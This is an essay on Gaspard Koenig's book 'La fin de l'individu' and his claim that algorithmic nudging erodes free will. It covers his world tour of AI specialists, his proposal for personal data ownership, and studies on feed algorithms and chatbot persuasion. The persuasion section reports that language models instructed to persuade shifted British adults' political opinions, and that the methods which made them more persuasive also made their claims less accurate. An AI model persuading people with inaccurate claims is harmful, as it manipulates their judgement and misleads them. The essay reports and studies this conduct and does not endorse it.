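# Gaspard Koenig on AI and free will: the Thinkerview interview and "La fin de l'individu"

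## The interview, the book and the journey behind it

The French philosopher Gaspard Koenig argues that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens free will, by which he means people's power to make choices that are truly their own. He worries that people will find algorithms so convenient that they hand over one decision after another, until little remains of the responsible individual on whom liberal societies depend. He does not expect machines to wipe out humanity or put most people out of work.

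Koenig makes the argument most fully in his book *La fin de l'individu* ("The End of the Individual"), a 400-page travelogue and essay published in September 2019 in partnership with the magazine *Le Point*. In *Conference of Gaspard Koenig* (2020), SKEMA Business School summarised the argument for the audience of a talk in Paris, saying that AI will erode our capacity for critical judgement and already does when people blindly follow an algorithm's choice of film or route.

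Koenig was born in 1982 and studied philosophy at an École normale supérieure, one of France's elite colleges. According to the interview *Gaspard Koenig* (2016), he wrote speeches for Christine Lagarde when she was France's finance minister, then advised the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in London on strategy. In 2013 he founded GenerationLibre, a think tank in the classical liberal tradition, whose followers put individual liberty first and distrust concentrated power. He also writes novels and newspaper columns. According to the news site Worldcrunch, he was once a presidential candidate and keeps horses on a small farm in Normandy. More recently, in *Nature et liberté en 2050*, Koenig (2026) has turned to how the living world affects liberal thought.

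### Thinkerview

Koenig also gave an interview to Thinkerview, a French online channel that specialises in very long conversations. Searches of the channel's site, YouTube, PeerTube and podcast listings found no recording, date or transcript, so this account of his views is based on the book and his other interviews, such as ForkLog's *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia* from October 2023.

The channel still matters because of its stated aims, the first of which is to test ideas by finding their flaws and limits. Thinkerview also aims to hear points of view that get little media coverage and to grasp the full complexity of present and future problems. In *Searching for Sky*, the journalist Zak Vescera reports that the host is an anonymous former hacker who goes by "Sky". Guests sit in a plain grey chair and talk to a voice off camera for about two hours on average. The channel started in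 2013, grew quickly during the Yellow Vest protests of 2018, and had more than 1.1 million subscribers by the time Vescera wrote.

Vescera doubts that Sky tests guests' claims much. Sky rarely interrupts, and the channel has no live fact-checking. In 2016 the Belgian essayist Michel Collon claimed on the channel that the CIA was training European followers of the Islamic State in Saudi-financed camps. He offered no proof, and Sky did not press him for any. The format gives a philosopher room to develop a long argument, but it provides weaker evidence that the argument has withstood serious criticism.

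### The journey

The book's introduction opens with Koenig's rejected request for a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher in California best known for warning that a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) could destroy humanity. In *Das Ende des Individuums*, the 2021 German translation, Koenig gives the reply as "Sorry, I can't help you." He thinks it shows how distant the people who write algorithms are from the people who live under them. He adds that he would not be surprised if Gmail had generated it.

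He wanted to bridge that gulf by travelling, on foot and by plane. During earlier technological upheavals, he argues, thinkers, inventors and investors shared the same cities. Spinoza had Amsterdam, Adam Smith had Edinburgh and Marx had London. In his view, AI has no such capital, not even Silicon Valley, with its dormitory towns and its indifference to the humanities. So Koenig set out to piece together a virtual one by questioning 125 specialists in the places where they lived and worked. They were researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, professors, legislators and artists. Enjalbert (2019), announcing the book in *Philosophie Magazine*, noted that Koenig had only just come back from an earlier voyage, to the "land of freedoms".

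The trip took several months and went westward round the world, from Cambridge and Oxford to Boston, New York, Washington, San Francisco and Los Angeles, then to Shanghai, Beijing, Tel Aviv, Copenhagen and Paris. It had started in Facebook's European AI laboratories, where Koenig watched a researcher teach a program to predict from a single street image whether a car would pull out or a child would drop a ball. He stepped back from the screen, half afraid of seeing a line of code that described his own behaviour. In Los Angeles he visited John Gaughan, an illusionist who had spent decades rebuilding the Chess Turk, an eighteenth-century "automaton" that beat strong players with a human player hidden inside its cabinet. Gaughan told him that AI was also an illusion and belonged to the illusionist's world.

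Koenig says the journey ended with a discussion in Tel Aviv with the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. Copenhagen and Paris come later on the itinerary, so he presumably means the end of the inquiry. The inquiry had also started from Harari's bestseller *Homo Deus*, which predicts that AI will put an end to free will and, with it, liberalism.

Koenig is frank about the limits of what his trip can establish. He dropped the science stream at school after a few weeks, and he did not get past the introduction of the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. He often arrived in a city with a half-empty diary, which filled up as one meeting led to another. In Silicon Valley his cold emails failed, and he needed an introduction for almost every appointment. This method, which social scientists call snowball sampling, reaches well-connected, talkative people and misses those who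 refuse. Yudkowsky's absence is a gap in a book that dismisses superintelligence as a myth, though Koenig did visit Russell, who also takes the danger seriously, at his home in Berkeley.

The conversations are useful for finding out what lies behind a headline. In early summer 2018, newspapers around the world announced that an AI had beaten fifteen leading Chinese doctors at diagnosing brain tumours. Koenig thought this description was misleading. The machine had learned from tens of thousands of scans labelled by thousands of doctors, and he found it unsurprising that their pooled expertise outdid fifteen colleagues. Xiaowei Ding, the founder of VoxelCloud, a start-up that sells AI analysis of medical scans, confirmed this reading and dismissed contests between robots and doctors as advertising. His testimony is useful because he knows the trade, but his customers are doctors, so one would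 expect him to say this.

At Microsoft in New York, Koenig met Siddharth Suri, who studies the workers of Amazon Mechanical Turk. This online marketplace for tiny paid tasks, such as labelling pictures, is named after the chess machine. Koenig reports that the workers earn about two dollars an hour on average, and Suri estimated that around half of them leave and are replaced every six months. Their tasks keep changing but don't become fewer, because each problem a machine solves uncovers another that needs human help. Koenig cites this as a reason to doubt that robots will simply take over people's work.

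The 125 interviews can make Koenig's main claim plausible and concrete, but they cannot confirm it. Specialists can explain how a recommendation system works and what its builders want from it. Finding out whether its users decide less for themselves than they did before requires experiments on them or records of what they do.

### What Koenig means by AI

Francesca, a computer scientist from the University of Padua who had moved to IBM's research department, explained the technology to Koenig on a whiteboard. In the older kind of AI, programmers wrote rules and the computer followed them. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, worked this way and ran through millions of possible combinations in seconds. In machine learning, the programmer supplies data and the software finds the patterns in it. In the rest of the book, Koenig uses "AI" to mean machine learning.

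Koenig explains supervised learning with the example of recognizing a cat in a picture. Nobody can define exactly what a cat looks like in pixels, since any rule about four paws fails on a cat that has lost one. So people first label a huge number of pictures as showing a cat or not. The program then adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until it can estimate the probability that a new picture contains a cat. In reinforcement learning, the program instead receives a reward for good results and learns from its mistakes. Koenig counts automatic book and film recommendations as an application of this method. In unsupervised learning, the program works more or less on its own. All three methods can use neural networks, which are made of simple, connected processing units loosely inspired by the brain. Koenig attributes the AI boom of the 2000s and 2010s to the rediscovery of these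 networks, together with faster computers and the vast amount of data from the internet.

He concluded from Francesca's lesson that machines form no general concepts, and that a machine has to see nearly every cat before it can recognise them all, whereas a child needs to see only one. This conclusion is now dated, since current models can often recognise a new kind of object from a short description or a few examples, although this ability depends on earlier training on an enormous amount of data.

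Another point from the same lesson has lasted better and matters more for free will. Nobody can fully explain how the program got from the data to its answer, because the pattern in the weights does not translate into a list of reasons. Koenig describes a trade-off between effectiveness and explainability. We can ask a friend to explain their advice, but someone who takes advice from a machine-learning system may be acting on grounds that neither they nor the engineers can inspect.

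### The individual he wants to defend

Koenig also had a personal reason for travelling. As a liberal, he defends the idea of an autonomous individual who chooses freely and is responsible for their actions. He holds that this idea has more or less underpinned Western societies since the Enlightenment, and that it justifies individual rights, the market, the vote and criminal law.

Rights, markets, votes and courts all depend on people making their own choices. Rights protect a space in which people can run their own lives, and there is little point in guarding that space if something else runs their lives for them. A market is supposed to serve what customers want, but Koenig asks how the customer can always be right when an algorithm has produced the customer's motives. A vote carries authority because it is the voter's own judgement, and he wonders why people would still need a vote if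 a machine knew them better than they know themselves and proposed more rational decisions than theirs. A court that punishes an offender assumes that he could have told right from wrong and chosen otherwise. Koenig cites the US Supreme Court, which has treated free will as a condition of the whole legal system.

Not every liberal would accept that all these institutions depend on free will. Liberals can also defend them by their results: markets move goods to where people want them, elections remove bad governments without bloodshed, and prisons deter crime. Someone who relies on those arguments could dismiss the loss of free will, but perhaps not for long, because even the practical case for markets assumes that what people buy has something to do with what they want. Steering people's choices on a large scale would undermine that assumption.

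Liberals have traditionally held that you act freely if nobody threatens or compels you. Koenig suspects that this test is no longer enough, and that an act can be voluntary without being free. He asks what separates Google from the Chinese Communist Party if both use the same nudges (changes in how options appear that steer people without forbidding anything) for the same utilitarian end of producing the greatest overall welfare. His rhetorical question leaves out the Party's police, but it shows how far he is prepared to depart from other liberals. He accuses them of being worn out by centuries of fighting technophobes and too dazzled by progress to see the risk. He makes an exception for the investor Peter Thiel, a libertarian who often says that AI is communist because it centralises and standardises.

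In the German review *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2021) traces Koenig's criticism of AI to his classical liberalism. Koenig does not oppose technology in general. He makes fun of the poet Paul Valéry, who complained in the 1930s that neither post nor telephone had ever bothered Plato. He wants liberalism to adapt as it did after the crash of 1929, when it gave up the most radical form of laissez-faire and accepted some state regulation.

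The book has six chapters. In the first, Koenig uses the Chess Turk to argue that AI is an illusion, in the sense that it reproduces the results of human thought but not the process. In the second, he argues against the idea of superintelligence. The third, on what he calls the turnstile principle, contains the core of his case about free will and nudging. The fourth covers the consequences for art, science, the economy, law, politics, philosophy and religion, and the fifth compares China, Europe and the United States. In the sixth, Koenig proposes remedies, including a property right in personal data.

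## How Koenig thinks algorithms weaken free choice

In *Homo Deus*, Harari argues that science has already undermined free will in theory and predicts that technology will end it in practice. In the passage Koenig quotes, Harari describes a flood of useful devices and tools that take no account of individual free will. He concludes that democracy, the free market and human rights cannot survive this flood.

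Harari uses his own life as an example of how an algorithm could know people better than they know themselves. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper that reviewed Koenig's book, Harari says AI would have let him discover his homosexuality earlier and spared him much torment. This example is awkward for Koenig because the benefit is plain. The reviewer answers that the same algorithms would eliminate chance, which people need to avoid repeating themselves. Koenig adds that people would lose the freedom to rebel and to be wrong.

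### One turnstile at a time

Koenig takes Harari's prediction seriously but does not accept that it has to come true. His own argument, as von Ungern-Sternberg summarises it, starts with psychologists, economists and neuroscientists, who have each played down free will and together portray people as creatures whom others can and should steer. The best-known example from neuroscience is Benjamin Libet's finding in the 1980s that brain activity began to build up about a third of a second before people reported deciding to move a hand. Economists found that people tend to stick with the default option, so more employees save for a pension when their employer enrols them unless they object.

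The pension default is a nudge, since anyone can still opt out. It shows that people are easy to influence, but it doesn't show that they have no control over what they do, or that anyone ought to steer them. The argument for steering them also needs the value judgement that good results matter more than making the choice oneself. Koenig mainly disputes this judgement.

AI matters to the argument because it can tailor nudges to each person. A canteen manager who puts fruit at eye level does so for everybody, whereas a recommendation system can arrange products differently for each customer, based on what that customer did before. Similar systems can do the same for films, news, routes and romantic partners. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that simply telling such systems to improve our well-being in a reasonably liberal way would have the same pitfalls as nudging, which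 it treats as an earlier version of that idea.

Koenig accepts some uses of AI. He told ForkLog that he happily identifies plants with an app and doesn't feel that his phone is steering him towards anything. But he felt "under assault" from his new film projector, which only offered Netflix, Google Play and YouTube and required him to sign in to Gmail, after which an algorithm began pushing content at him. The app identifies a plant when he asks, whereas the projector's software is designed to influence what he will want next.

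Koenig thinks people accept this kind of influence because each instance is so minor. He calls this the "turnstile society". In Enjalbert's account, people pass from one turnstile to the next, dazed by comfort and efficiency, as algorithms take over hiring, guide judges' decisions and pick out spouses. Nobody decides to give up their freedom when they take the quicker route or watch the suggested film, and each of these choices may be sensible.

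The weak point in Koenig's argument is its assumption that small surrenders of choice add up. People have always delegated dull decisions to concentrate on important ones. In *Ethical Nudging*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues that some nudges promote autonomy in this way, by saving people's limited time and attention for what matters most to them. Someone who lets an app choose the route to work may think harder about whether to keep the job. Koenig's argument succeeds only if handing over one decision makes people more likely to hand over the next, or less able to refuse.

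Koenig thinks this process would end with people becoming "dividuals", a word he borrows from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. It is the opposite of "individual", which means something that cannot be divided. Koenig uses it for a person broken down into as many sets of digital coordinates as there are systems using their data. A bank has their credit score, a film service has their viewing history and a map app has their location. Each system can influence the part of life it has data on, but none deals with the whole person, who might have weighed the parts against each other.

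In the fourth chapter, Koenig describes what would happen to society if free will disappeared. There would be art without artists, because nobody would have created it. Scientists would no longer need causes, since correlations found by AI would make theories unnecessary, and the economy would not need a market once an algorithm could allocate resources. Law would have no culprits. If cars could not break the speed limit, for example, drivers would obey it whether or not they respected the law. Algorithms would neutralise both prejudices and traditions. People might keep their rights but lose democracy, whose slow procedures Silicon Valley despises. Koenig's list ends with philosophy without a subject and theology without God.

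Not all of these predictions depend on the argument about free will. Scientists could stop looking for causes because correlations are easier to find, even if free will were unaffected. The forecasts about law and democracy are closer to Koenig's main point, since blame and voting both presuppose that people make their own decisions.

### The ladder and the road

Koenig also thinks that an algorithm offers him the choice that is best for society as a whole, which may not be the best one for him. He illustrated this utilitarian logic for ForkLog with a ladder of ten rungs. Five people stand on rung 5, and four of them can move up to rung 7 if the other one drops to rung 3. The average then rises from 5 to 6.2. For a system that maximises the average, this is a good decision, even though one person has lost two rungs.

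This objection is familiar in philosophy. In 1971, John Rawls argued that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons because it lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. But the ladder example illustrates unfairness, and Koenig's subject is free will. If an algorithm moved all five people up to rung 7 without asking them, nobody would lose a rung, but Koenig would still have reason to object that they hadn't chosen to move.

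Koenig says navigation apps already work like the ladder. He told ForkLog that a GPS route improves traffic overall but is not necessarily the best one for the driver who follows it.

Such a system is possible. L'Humanité (2023), the French daily, retold an example from the economist Arthur Pigou in which 1,000 drivers an hour want to get from A to B, either by a long road or through a narrow street. The long road always takes an hour. The time through the street grows in proportion to the traffic, reaching an hour when all 1,000 drivers use it. Left to themselves, they all pick the street, because it can't be slower than the long road, and they all take an hour. If a central controller sends 500 of them the long way, the other 500 get through the street in 30 minutes, and the average falls to 45 minutes. The drivers on the long road are no worse off than before, but any one of them could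 save almost half an hour by disobeying.

An app that worked as Koenig describes would therefore have to keep the quicker route from half its users. Waze, a popular navigation app, doesn't seem to do this. The website The Agility Effect describes Waze as an individual tool that shows motorists the fastest route regardless of the areas the route crosses. It cites Antoine Courmont of Sciences Po, a Paris university, who found that this brings such apps into conflict with local authorities, which want to organise traffic according to a collective plan. Lorente Martínez argues in *When Accidents Become Design Choices* that the way route planners define their goal causes disruptive habits such as rat-running, in which drivers cut through side streets to avoid a jam.

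If these descriptions are right, the ordinary case is nearly the opposite of what Koenig describes. The app helps the individual driver and harms the people who live along the side streets. Koenig could still make the weaker claim that a company could start sacrificing some drivers' interests to the general flow of traffic without their noticing. According to CNRS News' *Optimisation and ethics* (2025), the "best" route depends on what the user is looking for and on several other criteria, not all of them obvious. A driver can't tell from the screen which criteria the app has used.

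### Is AI to blame, or utilitarianism?

In an otherwise admiring review, von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether Koenig's criticism of AI is really a criticism of utilitarianism. The reviewer grants that utilitarian thinking underlies many uses of AI. But the two need not go together, since AI can also serve a dictator or, the reviewer hopes, a free person.

Koenig can accept much of this. He told ForkLog that technology is neutral and that only particular commercial uses of it carry an ideology, so he could say that his book is about AI as companies and governments use it. But in the same interview he agreed with Thiel that AI is communist, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that technology is neutral. A neutral technology can't be communist, unless Thiel's remark is also only about how people use it.

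The commercial systems Koenig dislikes are also probably not utilitarian. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that platforms largely choose posts they expect to produce views, clicks and watch time. Watch time is good for a company's revenue but is a poor measure of people's welfare, so an algorithm that keeps someone watching until three in the morning isn't doing so for the collective good. Koenig's case might be stronger without the claim that algorithms pursue a collective optimum, because people have even less reason to let a system steer them if it is only trying to benefit its owner.

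An AI that does serve its user is a harder case for Koenig. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) proposes "Choice Engines" that would help people overcome missing information and their own biases while leaving them free to choose otherwise. He thinks such engines would respect people's different concerns because they could adapt to each person. He also warns that self-interested or badly informed actors could use the engines to exploit or manipulate people, and he wants legal safeguards. An earlier article, *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025), adds that the engines might take account of costs to other people, and might nudge or even require consumers to do the same. Engines that did this would start to resemble the system Koenig describes.

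Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies to Sunstein in terms close to Koenig's. The essay distinguishes agency, the ability to get what you want, from autonomy, the ability to work out for yourself what to want. Someone who accepts an engine's advice on a car may well get a better car, but if she never weighed the options, she has had no practice in judging. John Stuart Mill held that judgement, like muscle, improves only with use. After ten years of this she could still opt out, but she might no longer be very good at deciding when to. This is a better answer to von Ungern-Sternberg than the ladder, because the complaint would hold even if the engine took no account of the collective good.

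### Choice before algorithms

Advertisers, priests and parents shaped people's choices long before computers. Sunstein, in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, argues that objecting to nudging as such is pointless because somebody has to put the options in some order, and customs, traditions and even the weather nudge people too. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, wants to drop what he calls the fantasy that humans are absolutely self-sovereign. If people never had sole control over their choices, AI can't take it from them.

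Koenig partly agrees that such influences are old. He pointed out to ForkLog that Montaigne was already complaining in the sixteenth century about the craving for news that makes people break off a conversation to open a letter. Koenig's argument requires only that people have some control over their choices and could end up with less, not that they were ever perfectly independent. The long history of custom offers little reassurance, because Mill, whom liberals like to quote, thought that a person who does something just because it is the custom "makes no choice".

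Algorithms can now tailor influence more closely to each person. They can run a separate experiment on each user every evening to see what keeps him listening, which villages did not do with their residents. But a village could be much harder to leave than an app, and neighbours punished people who ignored its nudges. The available experiments answer only part of the question of whether AI leaves people with less control than the village or television did.

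### What the experiments measured

Research on ordinary nudges supports Koenig less than one might expect. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022) and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, impressive for such cheap measures. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied that successful nudges are more likely to be published than failed ones. When they corrected for this bias, the average fell to 0.04, close to nothing. An average over such different measures can hide some that work well, and changes to the default option did best in the original analysis. Still, people seem endlessly steerable partly because failed nudges often go unpublished.

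A platform is better placed than most academics because it can try many arrangements on its users and keep whichever works. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Those who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions. Gauthier and colleagues report that these users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no change in which party people supported.

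Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. Their browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. One group kept the normal feeds, and the others got one of five alternatives, such as a feed that promoted posts likely to appeal to both Democrats and Republicans. Across the five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. The new feeds had no detectable effect on most of what the researchers measured, including well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence. The true effect may be larger, because the extension only worked on desktop computers and participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

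Chatbots move opinions further, at least when someone instructs them to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinion by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had no such conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

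The same experiments count against one step in Koenig's argument. Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's initial opinion, age or party, added only 0.43 points on average. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked much better. So the models persuaded people mostly by offering what looked like reasons, and hardly at all by tailoring the message. Tailoring might work better for a platform with ten years of someone's clicks, which is far more information than these models had. But the experiments give little support to the fear that AI will find what sways each person. They do support a more ordinary concern, because the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

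### Changed choices and lost abilities

None of these experiments shows that people had become worse at choosing. A person who changes her mind after hearing new evidence is using her judgement, and she may reason well from claims that turn out to be false. Good teachers also change people's opinions without destroying their free will.

To test Koenig's stronger claim, researchers would have to take the machine away and see how people manage without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), whom Cosmos Institute cites, did this with high-school students. Those who could use ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice exercises but 17% lower on an exam taken without it. A second group, whose version gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, largely avoided the harm, so the damage depended on how the tool worked. The study also tested only mathematics, and someone who gets worse at mathematics, or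 at reading a map, can still decide for himself where he wants to go.

Other people in the experiment on X switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, and their opinions did not shift back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the conservative activists whom the algorithm had led users to follow, and whose posts kept filling their feeds after it was turned off. This is the closest example in these studies to one of Koenig's turnstiles, because it was easy to go through and turning off the algorithm didn't take people back. But users could have unfollowed those accounts at any time, and the experiment doesn't show whether they kept them out of habit or because they had come to like what they read.

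## Koenig's remedy: free judgement, data ownership and legal limits

Koenig reverses the French term for free will, *libre arbitre*, and defends *arbitre libre*, or free judgement. He thinks the usual idea of free will claims too much, and he does not try to show that people can choose independently of all causes. According to Enjalbert, he was inspired by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, who thought that a choice can be free even if causes determine it. This view lets Koenig accept findings like Libet's. Cavalli notes that Dennett thought such findings probably showed only a time lag between acting and consciously deciding.

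Koenig also quotes Leibniz, who held that the connection between causes and effects gives people a way out of fatalism. A sick man who believes fate has settled everything has no reason to call a doctor, but if his illness has causes, medicine can be one of the causes of his recovery. Koenig applies the same reasoning to algorithms, arguing that someone who knows what is influencing her can do something about it.

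Enjalbert gives two examples of free judgement. A driver takes the scenic route instead of the algorithm's optimised one, and a reader draws up the list of books from which a shop's system suggests others. The algorithm still finds the reader's next book, but she has judged freely because she thought about what she wanted and decided what the algorithm would work from. In Koenig's words, "we master the process" that comes before the choice. This also answers part of the worry about delegation, since people can hand over dull decisions as long as they set the terms. Koenig concedes that setting the terms takes time, money and skill.

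### Whose wishes are they?

Suppose the shop's system showed the reader every book on her list over the past ten years. She thinks hard about her taste and sincerely approves of it, but the system has shaped the taste she is judging by.

Philosophers raise a similar objection to compatibilism in general. Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who secretly manipulate a man's reasoning so that he decides to commit murder, though he still acts on desires he approves of. Most people would say the man isn't responsible. Pereboom then asks why anyone else is responsible, since nobody chose the genes and upbringing that made them who they are.

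In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett answered that causing is different from controlling. A controller wants you to do something, watches what you do and corrects you. Your genes and your past can't do that. This is a good defence against determinism, but it makes Koenig's problem worse. A recommendation system has a target, records each click and adjusts what it shows next, so by Dennett's standard it is much closer to a controller than an ordinary cause is.

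I find another compatibilist reply more useful here.

The test is whether the reader would keep her taste after learning where it came from, and whether she could drop it if she wanted to. Say she finds out that the shop promoted crime novels because they had the best margins. If she doesn't mind and still loves them, the taste is hers, just as it would be if she had picked it up from a teacher. If she feels cheated but can't find anything else to read, her judgement is less free. A wish can pass this test even if outside influences helped form it. The test also gives us reason to suspect systems that hide what they are doing or are hard to leave.

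The objector can answer that the system may also have shaped the standards she uses for this check. Compatibilists have no complete reply, but a bookshop rarely shapes everything about a person. She has friends, family and a job, and can use one part of her life to question another. That becomes harder if a single company supplies her news, films, shopping and the chatbot she consults about them.

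### The "prime directive"

In the German translation, Koenig's sixth chapter has the English title "Prime Directive". The phrase is best known from *Star Trek*, where it forbids starship crews to interfere with less advanced civilisations. Koenig explains his own use of it through an example in *Digital Feudalism*, an English version of an extract from the chapter. In New York he met Alex Elias, the founder of Qloo, a start-up that uses people's taste in one area, such as music, to recommend restaurants or even dates. Koenig found the idea frightening. But Elias had noticed that most Americans on Qloo named the Bible as their favourite book and the latest blockbuster as their favourite film, and he didn't want the system to keep steering everyone towards the same things. He added some randomness and let users control several of the criteria.

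Koenig calls this user control the directive "in action". He seems to mean that a person first states what the algorithm should look for, and the algorithm then optimises only within those limits. A "like" button doesn't do this, because the company still decides how to interpret it. The randomness has a separate purpose, to wake people up by showing them things their past behaviour would not have predicted. It partly answers the manipulation objection, since the reader of crime novels at least sees something else.

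Elias admitted that these features made Qloo less efficient and less profitable, because "most people want to disappear into the crowd". Koenig hopes that a free market in algorithms will gradually win people over, but it may not if Elias is right about his customers.

Koenig follows habits that he described to ForkLog as a kind of updated Stoicism. He has turned off all notifications and switches off his phone in the mornings while he writes. Before going somewhere new, he tries to memorise the route on Google Maps, with geolocation off. On the music service Deezer, he chooses from lists whose criteria he sets himself, such as "sonatas", and he writes his friends' birthdays in a diary. He leaves YouTube when his video ends, though he finds it difficult. He calls these tricks laughable as long as platforms have almost unlimited access to personal data, so he also wants to change the law.

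### Owning one's data

Koenig's think tank, GenerationLibre, set out the legal proposal in January 2018 in *My data are mine*, a report by Léger, Landreau and others (2018). Everyone would become the sole owner of their personal data and could make contracts with platforms. In GenerationLibre's press release, *Mes data sont à moi* (2018), Koenig said that he would either keep his data and pay for access to Facebook or sell the data at a market price.

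He defended the idea at greater length against Pierre Bellanger, the founder of the radio station Skyrock, in a debate published as Bellanger and Koenig (2018), *Données personnelles*. Koenig argued that people already trade their data for services, but by crude barter. Someone who posts on Facebook every two minutes gets much the same service as someone who never posts. Nobody can negotiate the terms, and he cited an estimate that an average American would need two to three months to read all the terms they accept in a year.

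Owners could instead set different terms for each kind of data. Koenig might give his health data to researchers for free, sell his shopping data, and pay for Waze so that he can keep his location private. A digital wallet would store these terms, and each website would have to accept them before receiving any data. Intermediaries, modelled on the societies that collect royalties for musicians, would negotiate the tiny payments. Koenig says the money is secondary. He compares the data owner to a peasant who owns his land and may grow only brambles on it if he likes.

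GenerationLibre argued in a follow-up report (2019) that internet users are easy to manipulate because they have no price signal. But people can learn from a price only what their data is worth, not what the buyer will do with it. An advertiser who buys someone's browsing history can steer her just as well as one who took it for free. Ownership protects free judgement only if people refuse to sell their data or attach conditions to the sale. After Koenig presented the plan on a popular television show, a great many young viewers wrote to ask him where they could collect the money.

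The head of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, objected that people would end up selling their kidneys. Koenig replied that companies already make money from personal data, so the only question is whether the people who produce it get a share. He appealed to John Locke's principle that every man has a property in his own person.

Bellanger raised a more damaging objection, that hardly any data concerns only one person. He had supported data ownership himself in a 2014 book, but changed his mind for this reason. He compared data to a ball of wool that unwinds when you pull one end. An address book contains other people's details. If volunteers share their supermarket receipts with researchers, the receipts might reveal a shopping pattern linked to colon cancer, and an insurer could then charge more to a shopper with the same pattern who never joined the study.

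Koenig thought technology would eventually divide shared data among its owners. Everyone in a group photograph, for example, could decide whether software may recognise their face. A photograph is an easy case because everyone in it can claim a share. But the shopper has no share to withhold, because she is not in the study. She could refuse to show the insurer her own receipts, though the insurer might take her refusal as a bad sign.

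In *Too Much Data* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and other economists worked out how this affects the price of data. Their reasoning can be illustrated with two sisters who have similar tastes and health. Each would want at least €10 to give up her privacy completely, and complete information about either sister is worth €7 to a platform. If one sister's data revealed nothing about the other, neither would sell, which would be the right result because each values her privacy more than the platform values the information.

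Now suppose that each sister's data also reveals 80% of the information about the other. If the elder expects the younger to sell, she expects to lose €8 of privacy whatever she does. She has only €2 left to protect, so she will sell her own data for anything more than €2. The younger reasons the same way. The platform pays a little over €4 for information worth €14, while the sisters lose privacy worth €20. Both sisters agreed to sell at the market price, but the three parties together are €6 worse off.

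The sisters would do better if they agreed not to sell, but millions of strangers can't easily agree to this, and each can assume that many people like her have already sold. A data cooperative could help. Koenig belonged to one, myCo, whose members pooled their data, had one vote each and shared the proceeds equally. A cooperative of the two sisters would ask for €20, and the platform would refuse to buy. To work on a larger scale, a cooperative would need to include most of the people whose data reveals information about one another. Such an arrangement comes close to Bellanger's view that data is a common good in which individuals keep rights. Koenig resisted this view because he feared that the state would end up controlling everything.

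In November 2023 Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice similar to the one Koenig proposes, between paying a monthly fee and accepting personalised advertising. The European Commission fined it €200 million in April 2025, because EU competition rules require the largest platforms to offer users who refuse such advertising an equivalent service that uses less of their data. Koenig thinks people who refuse should pay, since otherwise they benefit from other people's data without sharing their own. He accepts that poorer people would then find privacy harder to afford, and proposes a universal basic income to address this. Until a country has one, mainly people with money to spare would be able to buy privacy under his scheme.

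### Three regions and the price of freedom

Koenig's fifth chapter links each region's approach to AI to an old tradition of thought. As von Ungern-Sternberg summarises it, China follows Confucius and embraces the technology no matter how much freedom it gives up. Europe follows the Stoics and loves freedom, but its hostility to technology is suicidal. The United States, with its Protestant tradition, takes a middle way.

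Koenig told ForkLog that virtue in a Confucian society means fitting in, so Chinese people can see a system that guides everyone towards the common good as morally right. Engineers at Alibaba thought it normal to share data with the police. He admits that the optimism he found in China was contagious, and he met Europeans there who had come to accept facial-recognition cameras in schools. He wants Europeans to study China as Tocqueville studied America, to see where a society governed by AI is heading and work out their reasons for refusing it.

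Koenig's contrast between a China that steers people and a West that values the individual is too neat, however, and ancient philosophy is a poor guide to current rules. In March 2022, China began requiring recommendation services to let users switch off personalised recommendations, more than a year before the EU's comparable rule began to apply. The Chinese state keeps access to people's data, though, so the Chinese rule protects them from companies but not from the government.

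Koenig admits that his proposals would make AI less effective. AI works better with more data, so a country that pools its data in a few monopolies will have more efficient systems than one that lets people withhold theirs. Under data ownership, he writes, smart cities would be less smart and self-driving cars less autonomous, and there would be more accidents and carbon emissions. In exceptional cases a court could let the state take over vital data, just as the state can expropriate land for a railway. Otherwise he accepts these drawbacks, because a society that leaves no room for people to deviate can't develop in ways nobody planned.

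This is persuasive for films and books, where people who refuse recommendations bear the consequences themselves. It is much less persuasive for road accidents, because the person who withholds the data may not be the one who gets hurt. Liberals since Mill have usually allowed the state to limit freedom to prevent harm to others, so Koenig may need his exception more often than he would like.

### What European law already provides

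Enjalbert describes Koenig's plan as a third way between giving up on the technology and leaving it to autocrats. The sixth chapter ends with a manifesto for Europe. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the manifesto is meant to defend people's freedom to wander, to live on the margins and to disagree. Several EU laws now address some of the same issues.

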